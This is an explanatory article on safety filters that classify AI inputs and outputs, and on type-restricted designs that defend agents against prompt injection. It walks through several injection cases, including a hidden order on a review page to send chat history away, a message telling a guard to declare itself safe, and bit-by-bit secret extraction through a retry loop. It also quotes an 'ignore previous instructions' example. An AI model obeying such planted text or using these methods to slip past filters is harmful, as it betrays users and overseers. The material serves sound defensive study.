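# Safety filters that only classify text: what they guarantee and what they leave open

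## How a filter classifies text without writing any

A safety filter reads the messages to or from an AI system and decides whether they may pass. Companies that run chatbots and similar products on top of a language model (a neural network that produces text) use filters to stop harmful requests and replies. Some filters are themselves language models and write their verdict in words. Others turn the text into a list of numbers, compare that list with patterns learned from examples, and return one entry from a fixed label set, a list of outputs that the designer wrote in advance, such as "allow" and "block".

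For example, a public chatbot might receive 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter would have to label about twelve messages a second, and the right label for 999 of every 1,000 would be "allow".

### Where the filter sits

A filter can check the user's message before it reaches the language model, the model's reply, or both. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a message labelled "safe" goes on to the model and any other message gets a generic refusal.

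A filter placed after the model reads the reply, which is sometimes the only place harm appears. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. They have an interest in the point because they are presenting their own output filter, but it holds regardless, since a filter that reads only the question has no access to the answer.

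Agents, which are language models that browse and act through software tools, also read text that no user typed. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning agent that fetches a review page where an attacker has hidden an order to send the user's chat history to an outside server. Such an order is a prompt injection, which is text in a language model's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. A filter between the web and the agent can drop the page before the agent reads it, if the filter recognises the attack.

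An output filter can check a reply once it is complete or while the model is producing it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that labels the user's prompt and then labels each new piece of the reply as it appears. The surrounding software decides whether to interrupt the conversation. Filters generally work this way, returning a label while other code does the blocking.

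### From text to label

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

The numbers then go into an encoder, a neural network that turns a whole text into embeddings and, as used here, produces no text. Most encoders in this field are based, directly or indirectly, on BERT, a Google model from 2018. For every token, the encoder computes a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens. Ayub and Majumdar, in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, give the example of "apple", whose numbers differ depending on whether the text is about fruit or the technology company.

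A filter usually needs one list of numbers for the whole message, so a further step pools the token lists into one. Zheng and colleagues considered three ways to do this: use the list for a special token that BERT adds to every text, take the largest value in each position, or take the average. Their best filter used the average. The pooled list is called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. An embedding's length does not depend on the length of the text. The three embedding models that Ayub and Majumdar tested produce embeddings of 1,536, 1,024 and 384 numbers.

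An encoder's training determines which texts it places close together. Zheng and colleagues avoided encoders trained to detect logical contradiction because they wanted the embedding to capture topic, and contradictory statements are usually about the same topic. But a question about how to make a poison and a question about how to treat poisoning also share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so an embedding organised by topic may well put them near each other. The later stages of the filter then have to separate them using whatever difference remains.

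The next step is comparison. The most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when each is drawn as an arrow from the origin. For embeddings a and b with n numbers each,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

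Suppose a filter uses two-dimensional embeddings and stores one harmful reference text, with embedding (0.8, 0.6). A new message has embedding (0.6, 0.8). Both embeddings have length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so their cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A second message has embedding (0, 1), and its cosine with the reference is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. The first message is about 16 degrees from the reference, and the second is about 53 degrees from it.

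Each of these cosines is a score, the number a classifier computes before it assigns a label. The threshold is the score at which the label changes from "allow" to "block". At a threshold of 0.9 the filter blocks the first message and allows the second, but lowering only the threshold to 0.5 would make it block both. The example chatbot's filter computes a million scores a day, and the operator's choice of threshold determines which messages the chatbot refuses.

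### Four ways to compare

The worked example compares a message with a single stored text. Real embedding classifiers have more than one stored text, and they differ in how they use them.

The most direct extension is to store many harmful examples and take the highest cosine between the message and any of them. The operator can then update the filter for a new kind of attack by adding one embedding to the store, with no retraining. But if the operator stores a harmless text by mistake, the filter will block every message close to it.

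A filter can reduce the influence of single examples by storing one average embedding for the harmful class, and often another for the harmless class, and scoring a message by how close it lies to each. This works when a class forms one cluster, but it can fail badly when the class covers unrelated subjects. Suppose harmful messages come in two sorts, with embeddings at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each sort has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with it. A harmless message whose embedding points midway between the two sorts has a cosine similarity of 1 with that average, higher than any of the harmful messages.

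A linear boundary on a frozen embedding replaces the stored texts with learned weights. "Frozen" means that training leaves the encoder alone. The score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

and the filter blocks when z is above zero. For embeddings of length 1, the two-dimensional example was already a filter of this form, with weights 0.8 and 0.6 and a constant of −0.9: the first message gets 0.06 and the second −0.30. Training improves on this by choosing the weights from thousands of labelled texts, where the example simply copied them from one. Logistic regression is the usual method, and it also converts z into a number between 0 and 1 that people read as a probability.

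A straight boundary may be too simple for the data. Ayub and Majumdar plotted the embeddings of 467,057 prompts, just under a quarter of them malicious, in two dimensions and found no clear gap between malicious and benign prompts. Such plots are weak evidence, since the two dimensions in the simplest of their three projections captured only about a quarter of the variation in the embeddings. In their classifier tests, which are stronger evidence, random forests beat logistic regression on all three embedding models. Random forests combine the votes of many decision trees and can draw boundaries that aren't straight. A random forest still outputs a score, so the rest of the filter doesn't change.

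The remaining method, fine-tuning, trains the encoder as well. The designer attaches a classification head, a small final layer with one output per label, and training adjusts the head and the encoder together until the outputs match the labels. The head's raw outputs are called logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With logits of −2 for "allow" and 3 for "block", the probability of "block" is e³ / (e⁻² + e³), or about 0.993. Because training changes the encoder, its embeddings no longer need to serve general purposes, and two texts that would have similar embeddings in a topic-based encoder can have very different ones.

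Some filters combine these methods. Zheng and colleagues first fine-tuned their encoder on triplets of texts, pulling together the embeddings of two texts with the same label and pushing away the embedding of a third with a different label. They then trained a separate small classifier on the encoder's embeddings.

### Probes

An operator who already runs a language model can also classify text with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations, also called hidden states, are lists of intermediate values that the model computes at every layer while it processes a message. A probe works much like a linear boundary on a frozen embedding, except that the chatbot's own language model serves as the encoder. The language model may go on to write a reply, but the probe returns only a score.

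According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a simple linear classifier could recover from a network's internal states, and only later used them as safety monitors. Probes are appealing because the network has already done most of the computation by the time they run.

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that a model's hidden states contain the information a filter needs. Saglam and colleagues recorded the hidden state of each input's last token, before the model generated anything, and tested whether a flat boundary could separate different groups of texts. In models with safety training, it could separate benign, harmful and adversarially framed prompts. Perfect separation is weak evidence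 when there are fewer texts than dimensions, because a flat boundary can then almost always split the texts, however they are labelled. Saglam and colleagues dropped two of their scientific topics for this reason. They also trained a small neural network on final-layer hidden states to act as a filter.

How well a probe works also depends on which activations it reads. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compared several types of activation in three models, using chemistry-related test sets. Probes on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, the two kinds of component inside each layer, did best. Probes on the residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer, often did worst, though earlier studies had used it widely.

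A probe can also learn the wrong thing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how early probes for truth failed on negated statements, which suggests that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. Embedding classifiers run the same risk. Their scores measure closeness to whatever separated the training examples, and the designer can specify what to detect only through those examples.

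To build HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues started from a small language model, removed the part that turns its final hidden state into words, and added a linear head with two outputs. They then trained the whole network, so the result is closer to a fine-tuned classifier than to a probe on a frozen model. At every token of a reply, the filter computes the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. It flags the reply if that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two consecutive tokens, so a filter's "threshold" may be a rule with more than one number.

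### Prompt Guard 2, an encoder filter in use

Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of openly available filters from Meta, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Both are fine-tuned BERT-family encoders with a classification head. *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, Meta's model card for the larger version, shows the whole process in a few lines of code. The tokenizer converts a plain string of text into token numbers, and the model returns two logits, one for each label. The code then finds the position of the larger logit and looks up the matching label, either "benign" or "malicious".

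Meta's developer documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* says the models "output only labels". Strictly, the network outputs two logits, and a line of ordinary code turns them into a label. The logits can also be converted into a malicious score. In the page's examples, this score is 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a message that begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Picking the larger logit is the same as setting a threshold of 0.5 on the score, so an operator who wants a different threshold can skip that step and apply one to the score directly.

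The model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. For longer inputs, Meta recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel. A document of 2,000 tokens then needs at least four scans, each of which produces a label, and the operator's code has to combine the labels. The alternative is to cut the text off at the limit, as the default tokenizer in the filter by Zheng and colleagues does, but then anything after the cut doesn't affect the label.

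Meta applies the label "malicious" only to prompts that explicitly try to override the instructions a model has already received, whether or not the content is harmful. A polite request for a poison recipe makes no such attempt, so the filter should label it "benign". Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, written for a software package that wraps the filter, notes that it screens only prompts, not replies. If the 1,000 harmful messages on the example chatbot are mostly plain requests for dangerous information, Prompt Guard 2 could work exactly as designed and let most of them through. The operator would need another filter, trained on other labels, to catch those requests.

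### How a generative guard model reaches its verdict

A generative guard model is a language model used as a filter that writes its verdict in words. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) set the pattern by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters to classify conversations. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that most later guards have followed this pattern, but argues that an encoder would be a more natural fit when the set of labels is fixed.

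Such a guard takes a written prompt as input. The current template for Llama Guard 4, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, opens with a task description, lists the forbidden content categories with codes such as S1 for violent crimes, and then quotes the conversation. It ends with instructions to answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, to list the codes of the violated categories on a second line. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the list of categories.

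The guard then generates its answer as any language model does. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands or more, and softmax turns these into probabilities. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. The process that produces the verdict "unsafe" could have produced any other word. Fine-tuning makes the two expected verdicts far more probable than everything else, but the other tokens still have some probability, and the template's instructions about the first line are only more text for the model to process.

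A generative guard can supply a score too. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue entry for an earlier model in the series, explains that the score comes from the probability of the first token of the answer. An operator could use the guard as a classifier by comparing that probability with a threshold, without letting it write anything. In ordinary use the guard writes an answer, and the operator's code has to turn that text into a decision. According to Mozilla.ai's page on its *Llama Guard* wrapper, for example, the wrapper produces no score and passes the raw generated text to the calling program as an "explanation".

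## What the filter can never output, and why

An embedding classifier ends in ordinary code that compares a score with a threshold and returns a label. For a filter with two labels, the code can be as short as this:

```
score = model(text)
if score <= threshold:
    return "allow"
return "block"
```

The output guarantee is the claim that for every possible input the filter returns a member of its fixed label set and nothing else. To state it precisely, let x be any text and let θ stand for everything that training produces, including the encoder's weights and the threshold. The filter is a function f, and the claim is

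f(x, θ) ∈ {allow, block} for every x and every θ.

Reading the code is enough to prove that the filter can only return "allow" or "block". The code has two return statements, and each returns a fixed string that the designer typed. If the comparison in the second line is true, the program returns "allow". Otherwise, it goes on to the last line and returns "block". This is true regardless of what the text says, how training went or whether the score makes sense, so it holds even for an encoder with random weights or one whose training data an attacker has poisoned.

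The proof also covers a score of NaN ("not a number"), a special value that arithmetic errors inside a network can produce. Testing whether NaN is smaller or larger than something always gives false, so the code above returns "block". If the code instead blocked when the score exceeded the threshold and allowed otherwise, NaN would lead to "allow". Both versions satisfy the output guarantee, but the second lets through any message that makes the score NaN.

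Prompt Guard 2 has the same guarantee without an explicit threshold. It outputs the label at the index of the larger of its two logits, which can only be 0 or 1, and its label table has an entry for each.

The filter can also crash or run out of time and return nothing. The guarantee covers only what the filter returns, so the designer has to decide what the calling software does when no label arrives. Treating a missing label as "block" is the cautious choice.

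### Conditions on the surrounding software

The proof is short because it assumes several things, including that the designer wrote down the whole label set before the filter runs. A filter that loads its category names from a customer's settings can return any name in those settings, so anyone who can edit them can add a sentence for the filter to return.

Ordinary code must also enforce the set of possible outputs, as the return statements do in the example. The weights must be only numbers that the code multiplies and adds. This isn't guaranteed, because some model file formats allow a file to run a program when the software loads it.

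Finally, each label must trigger only a response that someone has vetted. "Block" might trigger a fixed refusal that a person wrote and reviewed. If it instead prompts a language model to write an explanation, the proof about the label doesn't cover the text the user sees. The Llama Guard wrapper that passes along the guard's raw output as an "explanation" would break this condition if the calling program showed that output to users.

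"Allow" needs the same scrutiny, because it normally sends the user's message on to the language model, and that message may be harmful. The output guarantee covers only what the filter itself writes, so it doesn't protect against harmful messages the filter lets through.

### Why a refusal rate is weaker evidence

Companies also train language models to refuse harmful requests. This training makes harmful replies less probable, but every text keeps some probability, as it does when a generative guard gives its verdict. The code at the end of such a model can return any text, so reading that code cannot prove that the model will never return a harmful reply. A developer can instead test the model and report how often it refused.

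If a model refuses all 3,000 independent harmful prompts in a test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, the example chatbot, which receives 1,000 harmful messages a day, would fail about once a day.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report figures that show the same effect. They attacked a banking agent of their own design, and it resisted all 291 runs in one of two groups of attacks, but the 95% confidence interval for its resistance is 96.2% to 100%. They ran each of 97 combinations of task and attack three times, and the interval is what 97 independent successes would give.

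These calculations also assume that future inputs resemble the test prompts, and attackers look for inputs that don't. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) count both safety training and input and output filters among the probabilistic defences that give no strong assurance against prompt injection. For filters, that is correct about the choice of label. An embedding classifier, like any other filter, can wrongly label a message "allow", and developers have to measure how often it does. The proof establishes only which strings the filter can output. For a model trained to refuse, developers have to rely on measurement for that as well.

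### How much a label can carry

A small label set also limits how much information the filter's output can carry. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures in bits how much a program's output reveals about its input. It treats the program as a channel from the input to the reader of the output. The channel's capacity is the most information that one run can convey, whatever the probabilities of the inputs.

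For a program with k possible outputs, the capacity is at most log₂(k) bits. To see why, write X for the input and O for the output. The information that the output carries about the input is

I(X; O) = H(O) − H(O | X)

Here H(O) is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain a reader is about the output before seeing it. H(O | X) is the uncertainty that remains if the reader already knows the input. It can't be negative, so I(X; O) is at most H(O). Entropy over k outcomes is at most log₂(k), which it reaches when all k are equally likely.

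*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the bound in much the same way and shows that a program reaches it exactly when the input fully determines the output and the outputs are equally likely. *Studying Maximum Information Leakage Using Karush-Kuhn-Tucker Conditions* (2009) already calls the result for deterministic programs well known. A randomized filter can't exceed the bound either, because the argument doesn't assume that the same input always gives the same output.

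The bound describes the worst case, and ordinary use can reveal far less. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) analyzes a password check with two outcomes. When the password is a random string of 64 bits, a check almost always fails and reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. When both outcomes are equally likely, it reveals 1 bit. Similarly, if the example chatbot's filter blocks one message in 1,000, each verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average. But an attacker who chooses the messages can make the two labels equally likely and use the full bit.

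The same limit applies to guessing. Suppose an observer has one attempt to guess a secret whose most likely value has probability p. For each of the k outputs, the chance that this output appears and the observer's best guess is right is at most p, so the total chance of success is at most k × p. A two-label verdict therefore at most doubles the observer's chances. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) credits Köpf and Smith with showing that measuring leakage this way also gives a capacity of log₂(k).

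For example, a message might contain a random four-digit PIN. An observer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it before seeing the verdict, and at most a 2 in 10,000 chance afterward. After 14 verdicts on messages containing the same PIN, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences of labels, more than the 10,000 possible PINs, so the bound no longer rules out that the observer knows the PIN exactly.

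The capacity grows quickly as a filter returns more detail:

| What the filter returns | Possible outputs | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow" or "block" | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Safe" or one of 14 harm categories | 15 | 3.9 bits |
| A separate yes or no for each of 14 categories | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 | 14 bits |
| A 32-bit score | at most 2³² | 32 bits |
| An embedding of 768 such numbers | at most 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ | 24,576 bits (3,072 bytes) |
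| 1,000 binary verdicts in sequence | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits (125 bytes) |

The figure for the score is too high, because only about a quarter of the values in the standard 32-bit format lie between 0 and 1. A score in that range carries just under 30 bits, which is still far more information than the threshold's label contains.

A filter that returns an embedding along with its label loses most of the benefit of a small label set. A 3,072-byte embedding is large enough to hold about 500 words of plain English, and people can sometimes recover much of a text from its embedding.

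Because a filter runs repeatedly, its verdicts can together carry information. A thousand verdicts can carry 125 bytes, enough for a sentence of about 20 words. The example chatbot's filter returns a million verdicts a day, which could carry 125,000 bytes to someone who controlled the messages and saw every verdict.

How fast the total grows depends on what happens between verdicts. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) shows that for a large class of deterministic systems, the capacity grows either linearly or logarithmically with the length of the interaction. For a chatbot that carries on after every verdict, the growth is linear. If the chatbot instead ends the session at the first "block", a session of up to 1,000 messages has only 1,001 possible records, because the block can come at any of the 1,000 positions or not at all. The record therefore carries at most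 log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits. Starting a new session resets the count, so the designer also has to limit how many sessions an attacker can open.

This kind of leak can come from code that nobody thinks of as part of the filter. Garby and colleagues examined CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that tracks which data an agent may send where. When a run fails, a loop outside the tracked part of CaMeL retries it. Each attempt reveals whether the security policy blocked it, which is one bit. An attacker who can make the loop repeat can extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

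The number of bits in an output doesn't measure how much harm it can do. One bit can't hold a synthesis route for a poison, but it can unlock an electronic door. When a safety filter wrongly returns "allow", that single bit lets an entire harmful message through.

### The guarantee comes from the interface

These arguments depend on the code that produces the final output, not on embeddings, so a language model can have the same guarantee if code restricts its output to the same labels.

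One method is constrained decoding, in which ordinary code removes the forbidden tokens before the software picks the next one. Suppose the logits are 5 for "Sure", 3 for "safe" and 2 for "unsafe". An unconstrained model would most likely output "Sure". If code removes every token except the two verdicts, softmax divides all the probability between them, giving "safe" 0.73 and "unsafe" 0.27. When a label has several tokens, the code keeps only the tokens that continue a permitted label at each step.

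Constrained decoding can also enforce more complicated formats. Costa and colleagues note that the software that runs language models already uses it for tool calls, where the model must produce a request that a program can parse. A designer describes the permitted format in a schema, which lists the output's fields and the type of value each may contain.

Asking for a format in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tests nine language models on formats that developers request through prompts alone. One of its prompts includes the sentence "Any response starting with backticks or prose will be rejected." This warning may well make a correct format more likely, but the model can still write prose, and only code can reject that response.

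*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that remember earlier requests, uses two methods to restrict the output of a model that reads untrusted text. The prompt tells the model to return exactly one object that matches the schema, and the programming interface enforces the schema. Only the enforcement could support a proof of what the model can never output.

The prompt in *SPA* also includes an instruction to report failure through a schema value, where one exists. A filter designer can copy this by adding a third label, such as "unsure", that sends the message to a human reviewer. The label set then has a capacity of 1.58 bits, and the model has a valid output for cases it can't decide.

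Another method is to let the model write freely and have code compare the result with the list of labels. If the text matches none of them, the code has to discard it and return a label such as "block". If the code included the unmatched text in an error message, the filter could output anything the model writes.

A language model with a restricted output can still choose the wrong label. In the example above, suppose a message contains an instruction to declare it safe, and this raises the logit for "safe" from 3 to 6. The probability of "safe" then rises from 0.73 to 0.98. The attacker still can't make the guard write anything except the two verdicts, but a "safe" verdict is sufficient if the attacker only wants the message to get through.

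A language model restricted to outputting labels has the same output guarantee as an encoder, but the guarantee is easier to remove. An encoder with a classification head has no text output to restore, while the language model still has the parts that write text, and changing a single setting could let it write freely.

### From the Dual LLM pattern to bounded endorsement

Security researchers have used restricted outputs for the related problem of letting an agent use information from untrusted text without obeying instructions hidden in it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools such as email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

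Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller gives the email itself to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and returns only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model then sends a command to display $VAR2 to the user. Its input never includes the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in either can't reach it.

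Willison's rule is that the privileged model must never receive unfiltered output from the quarantined model. He allows an exception when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because code can check that the output is exactly one of them before passing it on. This applies the output guarantee to a language model by checking its answer after it is written.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would waste the effort. With fixed categories, the code that could contain such a mistake only compares the output with a short list, so it is much easier to review than a system that passes whole documents around by name.

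*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into several designs for particular kinds of agent. In each design, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

In the action-selector pattern, the language model only chooses from a list of predefined actions and never sees their results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare it to a "switch" statement, which runs one of several prepared pieces of code. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order, refer the customer to the password settings, or refer the customer to the payment settings. With three actions, each choice carries at most 1.58 bits of information. The pattern also allows templates with blanks for the model to fill in, and a blank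 that accepts free text has no such limit.

This closely resembles a safety filter, which either passes a message on or refuses it. It also shows why someone has to vet the responses. If one of the chatbot's actions were "delete the customer's account", the list would still be fixed and the capacity just as small, but one wrong choice would do serious damage.

The map-reduce pattern handles many documents at once. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that must find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounting department. In the "map" step, a separate language model reads each file and returns only true or false, depending on whether the file contains an invoice. The "reduce" step collects the files marked true, and another language model writes and sends the email.

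An attacker can no longer use a malicious file to make the agent send them private files, but can still get the file marked as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker could have got the same result with a real invoice, so the false label gains the attacker little.

That reply doesn't work for a safety filter. Someone who gets a harmful request marked "allow" has gained what the filter exists to prevent, and couldn't have gained it with a harmless request. A one-bit error that would be a nuisance in the invoice system is a complete failure of the filter for that message.

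Costa and colleagues at Microsoft made the amount of information part of the security policy. Their system, FIDES, labels the data in an agent's memory to record whether it came from a trusted source and who may read it. These labels are separate from a safety filter's verdicts. Ordinary code checks them before the agent takes any action that matters.

FIDES also records the type of each value and ranks types by how much information they can carry. A Boolean (true or false) ranks lowest, followed by an enum (a value from a fixed list) and then a string, which can carry any amount. The planner can query a quarantined language model for a fact from an untrusted document and specify the type of the answer, which constrained decoding enforces. A policy may then let a Boolean from an untrusted source influence an important action, because the source's influence is at most 1 bit, but reject a string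 from the same source.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Without the policy checks, every agent design Costa and colleagues compared, including FIDES, was open to practical attacks. This is good evidence for checking policies in code, but it doesn't show that Booleans and enums can safely pass, because according to Garby and colleagues the evaluation never used the exception that lets them through.

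Garby and colleagues also object that such exceptions are hard to audit. A reviewer can't tell from a single run whether a small value that crossed the boundary was the intended answer or a leak. Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents. It requires the programmer to mark every such crossing with the command "endorse", which relabels a piece of untrusted data as trusted.

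The paper's example is an agent that reads an incoming email, sorts it into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The category comes from an untrusted email, so the language would normally stop it from reaching the function that sends mail, but endorsement allows it through. With n categories, the sender can influence the subject line by at most log₂(n) bits and can't insert any other text.

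The plain command would endorse any value, including a long string, so Garby and colleagues sketch a restricted version called "bounded_endorse". It compares the value with a list in the program. A value on the list is marked trusted. Any other value passes through unchanged but stays labeled untrusted, so a function that requires trusted data will reject it. The list has to be fixed in the code, because if the program received it while running, there would be no fixed n and so no fixed limit. A safety filter that loads its label names from a settings file has the same weakness.

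The main security theorems of LLMbda have machine-checked proofs, but Garby and colleagues leave proving a formal limit in bits for "bounded_endorse" to future work. The bound for a single call to a simple filter is much easier to prove, since it only requires counting the possible outputs.

Their banking agent also shows where the approach stops being useful. To pay a bill, it has to take an account number and an amount from an untrusted file. Neither comes from a short list, so "bounded_endorse" would reject them, and the agent has to rely on the user's decision to trust that file. A safety filter avoids this problem because the software that receives its verdict needs only the label.

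### Type-directed privilege separation

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by building three agents that have to act on the content of untrusted text, which the stricter forms of the Dual LLM pattern don't allow. In each agent, a quarantined part reads the untrusted text and passes typed values to a privileged part, which decides what to do.

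The values may be integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), Booleans or enums. For an enum, the designer writes the list of permitted strings and vets each one. The quarantined part may return several values together, but each must have one of these types. Jacob and colleagues enforce the format with the structured output feature that most model providers offer, so an operator who copies the design needs the provider to have built that feature correctly.

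They also limit arrays, which are lists of values, to a small maximum length, because a long list of harmless values can spell out a harmful text. In the standard numbering of characters, 72 stands for "H" and 105 for "i", so the list 72, 105 can represent "Hi". A list of 200 numbers could hold an instruction 200 characters long. In two of the three agents, the quarantined part sets the length of its lists, so without a limit, an attacker who controlled that part could make them as long as needed.

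The argument for integers is weaker than the argument for enums. Jacob and colleagues reason that an integer can't represent an instruction, since an instruction needs free text. But a single integer of unlimited size can encode any text by joining the character codes together. The claim therefore assumes that the privileged model won't decode the number and obey the result. This is plausible, since a language model has little reason to read 72105 in a product rating field as "Hi". But it is still an assumption about how a model behaves, which an enum doesn't need. A designer can remove it by having code restrict the integer to a range.

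The shopping agent searches an online store and buys a product that matches the user's request. Reviews come from strangers and may contain injections. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. If code enforces the range, there are 121 possible pairs, so each review carries at most 6.9 bits. The privileged part receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

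Jacob and colleagues used 500 shopping instructions from WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, and generated the reviews with GPT-4o. They ran each instruction five times and counted a result if it occurred in at least three runs. The attack added text to one review of the right product that claimed the product was a banned substance and the agent must leave the page.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's emails and returns a list of suggested times, chosen from a fixed set of one-hour slots. The privileged part compares these times with the user's calendar. A description of the meeting goes into the calendar entry by reference, so the privileged part never reads it. Jacob and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of people. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's full calendar, and succeeded if any email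 from the agent contained a marker phrase from the private entries.

The bug-fixing agent has the hardest job, which is to repair a program based on a bug report that anyone could have written. Its quarantined part reads the report and the code, then returns one of about 50 bug types, an estimate of the fix's size, and a list of suspicious places in the code. It identifies each file by its number in a list that the software makes before the run, so its output contains no file names or other free text.

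A planner that has never seen the report then writes three possible repair plans. A judge that has seen the report returns only the number of the best plan, which carries at most 1.58 bits. The privileged part receives that plan and the typed values and tries to fix the code. The test used 180 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a coding benchmark. The attack was an instruction, added to the end of the report, for the agent to create an unrelated file.

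| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The success rates for the undefended agents come from one particular injection for each task, and a different wording could have done better or worse. The zeros for the defended agents have a stronger basis because they follow from the design. Jacob and colleagues confirmed them by running the attacks on these agents, a test that can reveal a mistake in the code, such as a field that accidentally accepts free text.

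The two simpler agents completed about as many tasks as before, but the bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary language in bug reports, which may explain what the program should have done. A bug type with a list of line numbers can't convey that. The loss should therefore depend on how much of the original text the next part of the system needs, and code that only has to pass or refuse a message needs none of it. Finding a suitable set of fields also took considerable testing.

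### A false value can still be valid

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent manipulation through misinformation or deception. An attacker can cause the quarantined part to return false values that pass every check. In the bug-fixing agent, a false report could lead to a repair in the wrong file. In the calendar agent, an email could supply a meeting time that the sender never meant to keep. Jacob and colleagues distinguish these attacks from prompt injection because the agent is still doing the task the user gave it.

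Their experiments give little evidence of how much damage false values would do. They measured task completion only when there was no attack. An attack on the calendar agent counted as successful only if private data appeared in an email, and an attack on the bug-fixing agent only if the extra file appeared in the patch, so a wrong meeting time or a misdirected repair would have gone unnoticed.

The shopping test comes closer, because an attack counted as successful whenever it led the agent to visit the right product and then buy another. A review that persuaded the quarantined model to return a score of 0 could have contributed to the wrong purchase. But only one review of each product contained an attack, and the median limits the effect of a single score. With scores of 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9, changing one 9 to 0 lowers the median from 9 to 8. Changing three scores to 0 lowers the median to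 0, so an attacker who writes most of the reviews controls the result.

An operator could use the same method with several safety filters and block a message when most return "block". This helps only if the filters make different mistakes. In the shopping example, the attacker controls one review and honest customers write the others, but here every filter reads the same message, written by the attacker.

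*CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents that run on small language models, adds a check against the user's request. When an agent is about to take an action, such as sending a message or making a payment, some of the details may come from untrusted text. For fields that control the action, including Booleans and enums, *CapLite* keeps only values that the user's request states, so it can reject a value even if it is on the permitted list.

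The check works because the agent can compare the value with a trusted request. A filter on user messages has no such request to compare with, because the message it classifies is itself the untrusted text. If that message leads the filter to return "allow", the code can confirm that "allow" is on the list but not that it is correct.

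## Checking what else leaves the filter besides the label

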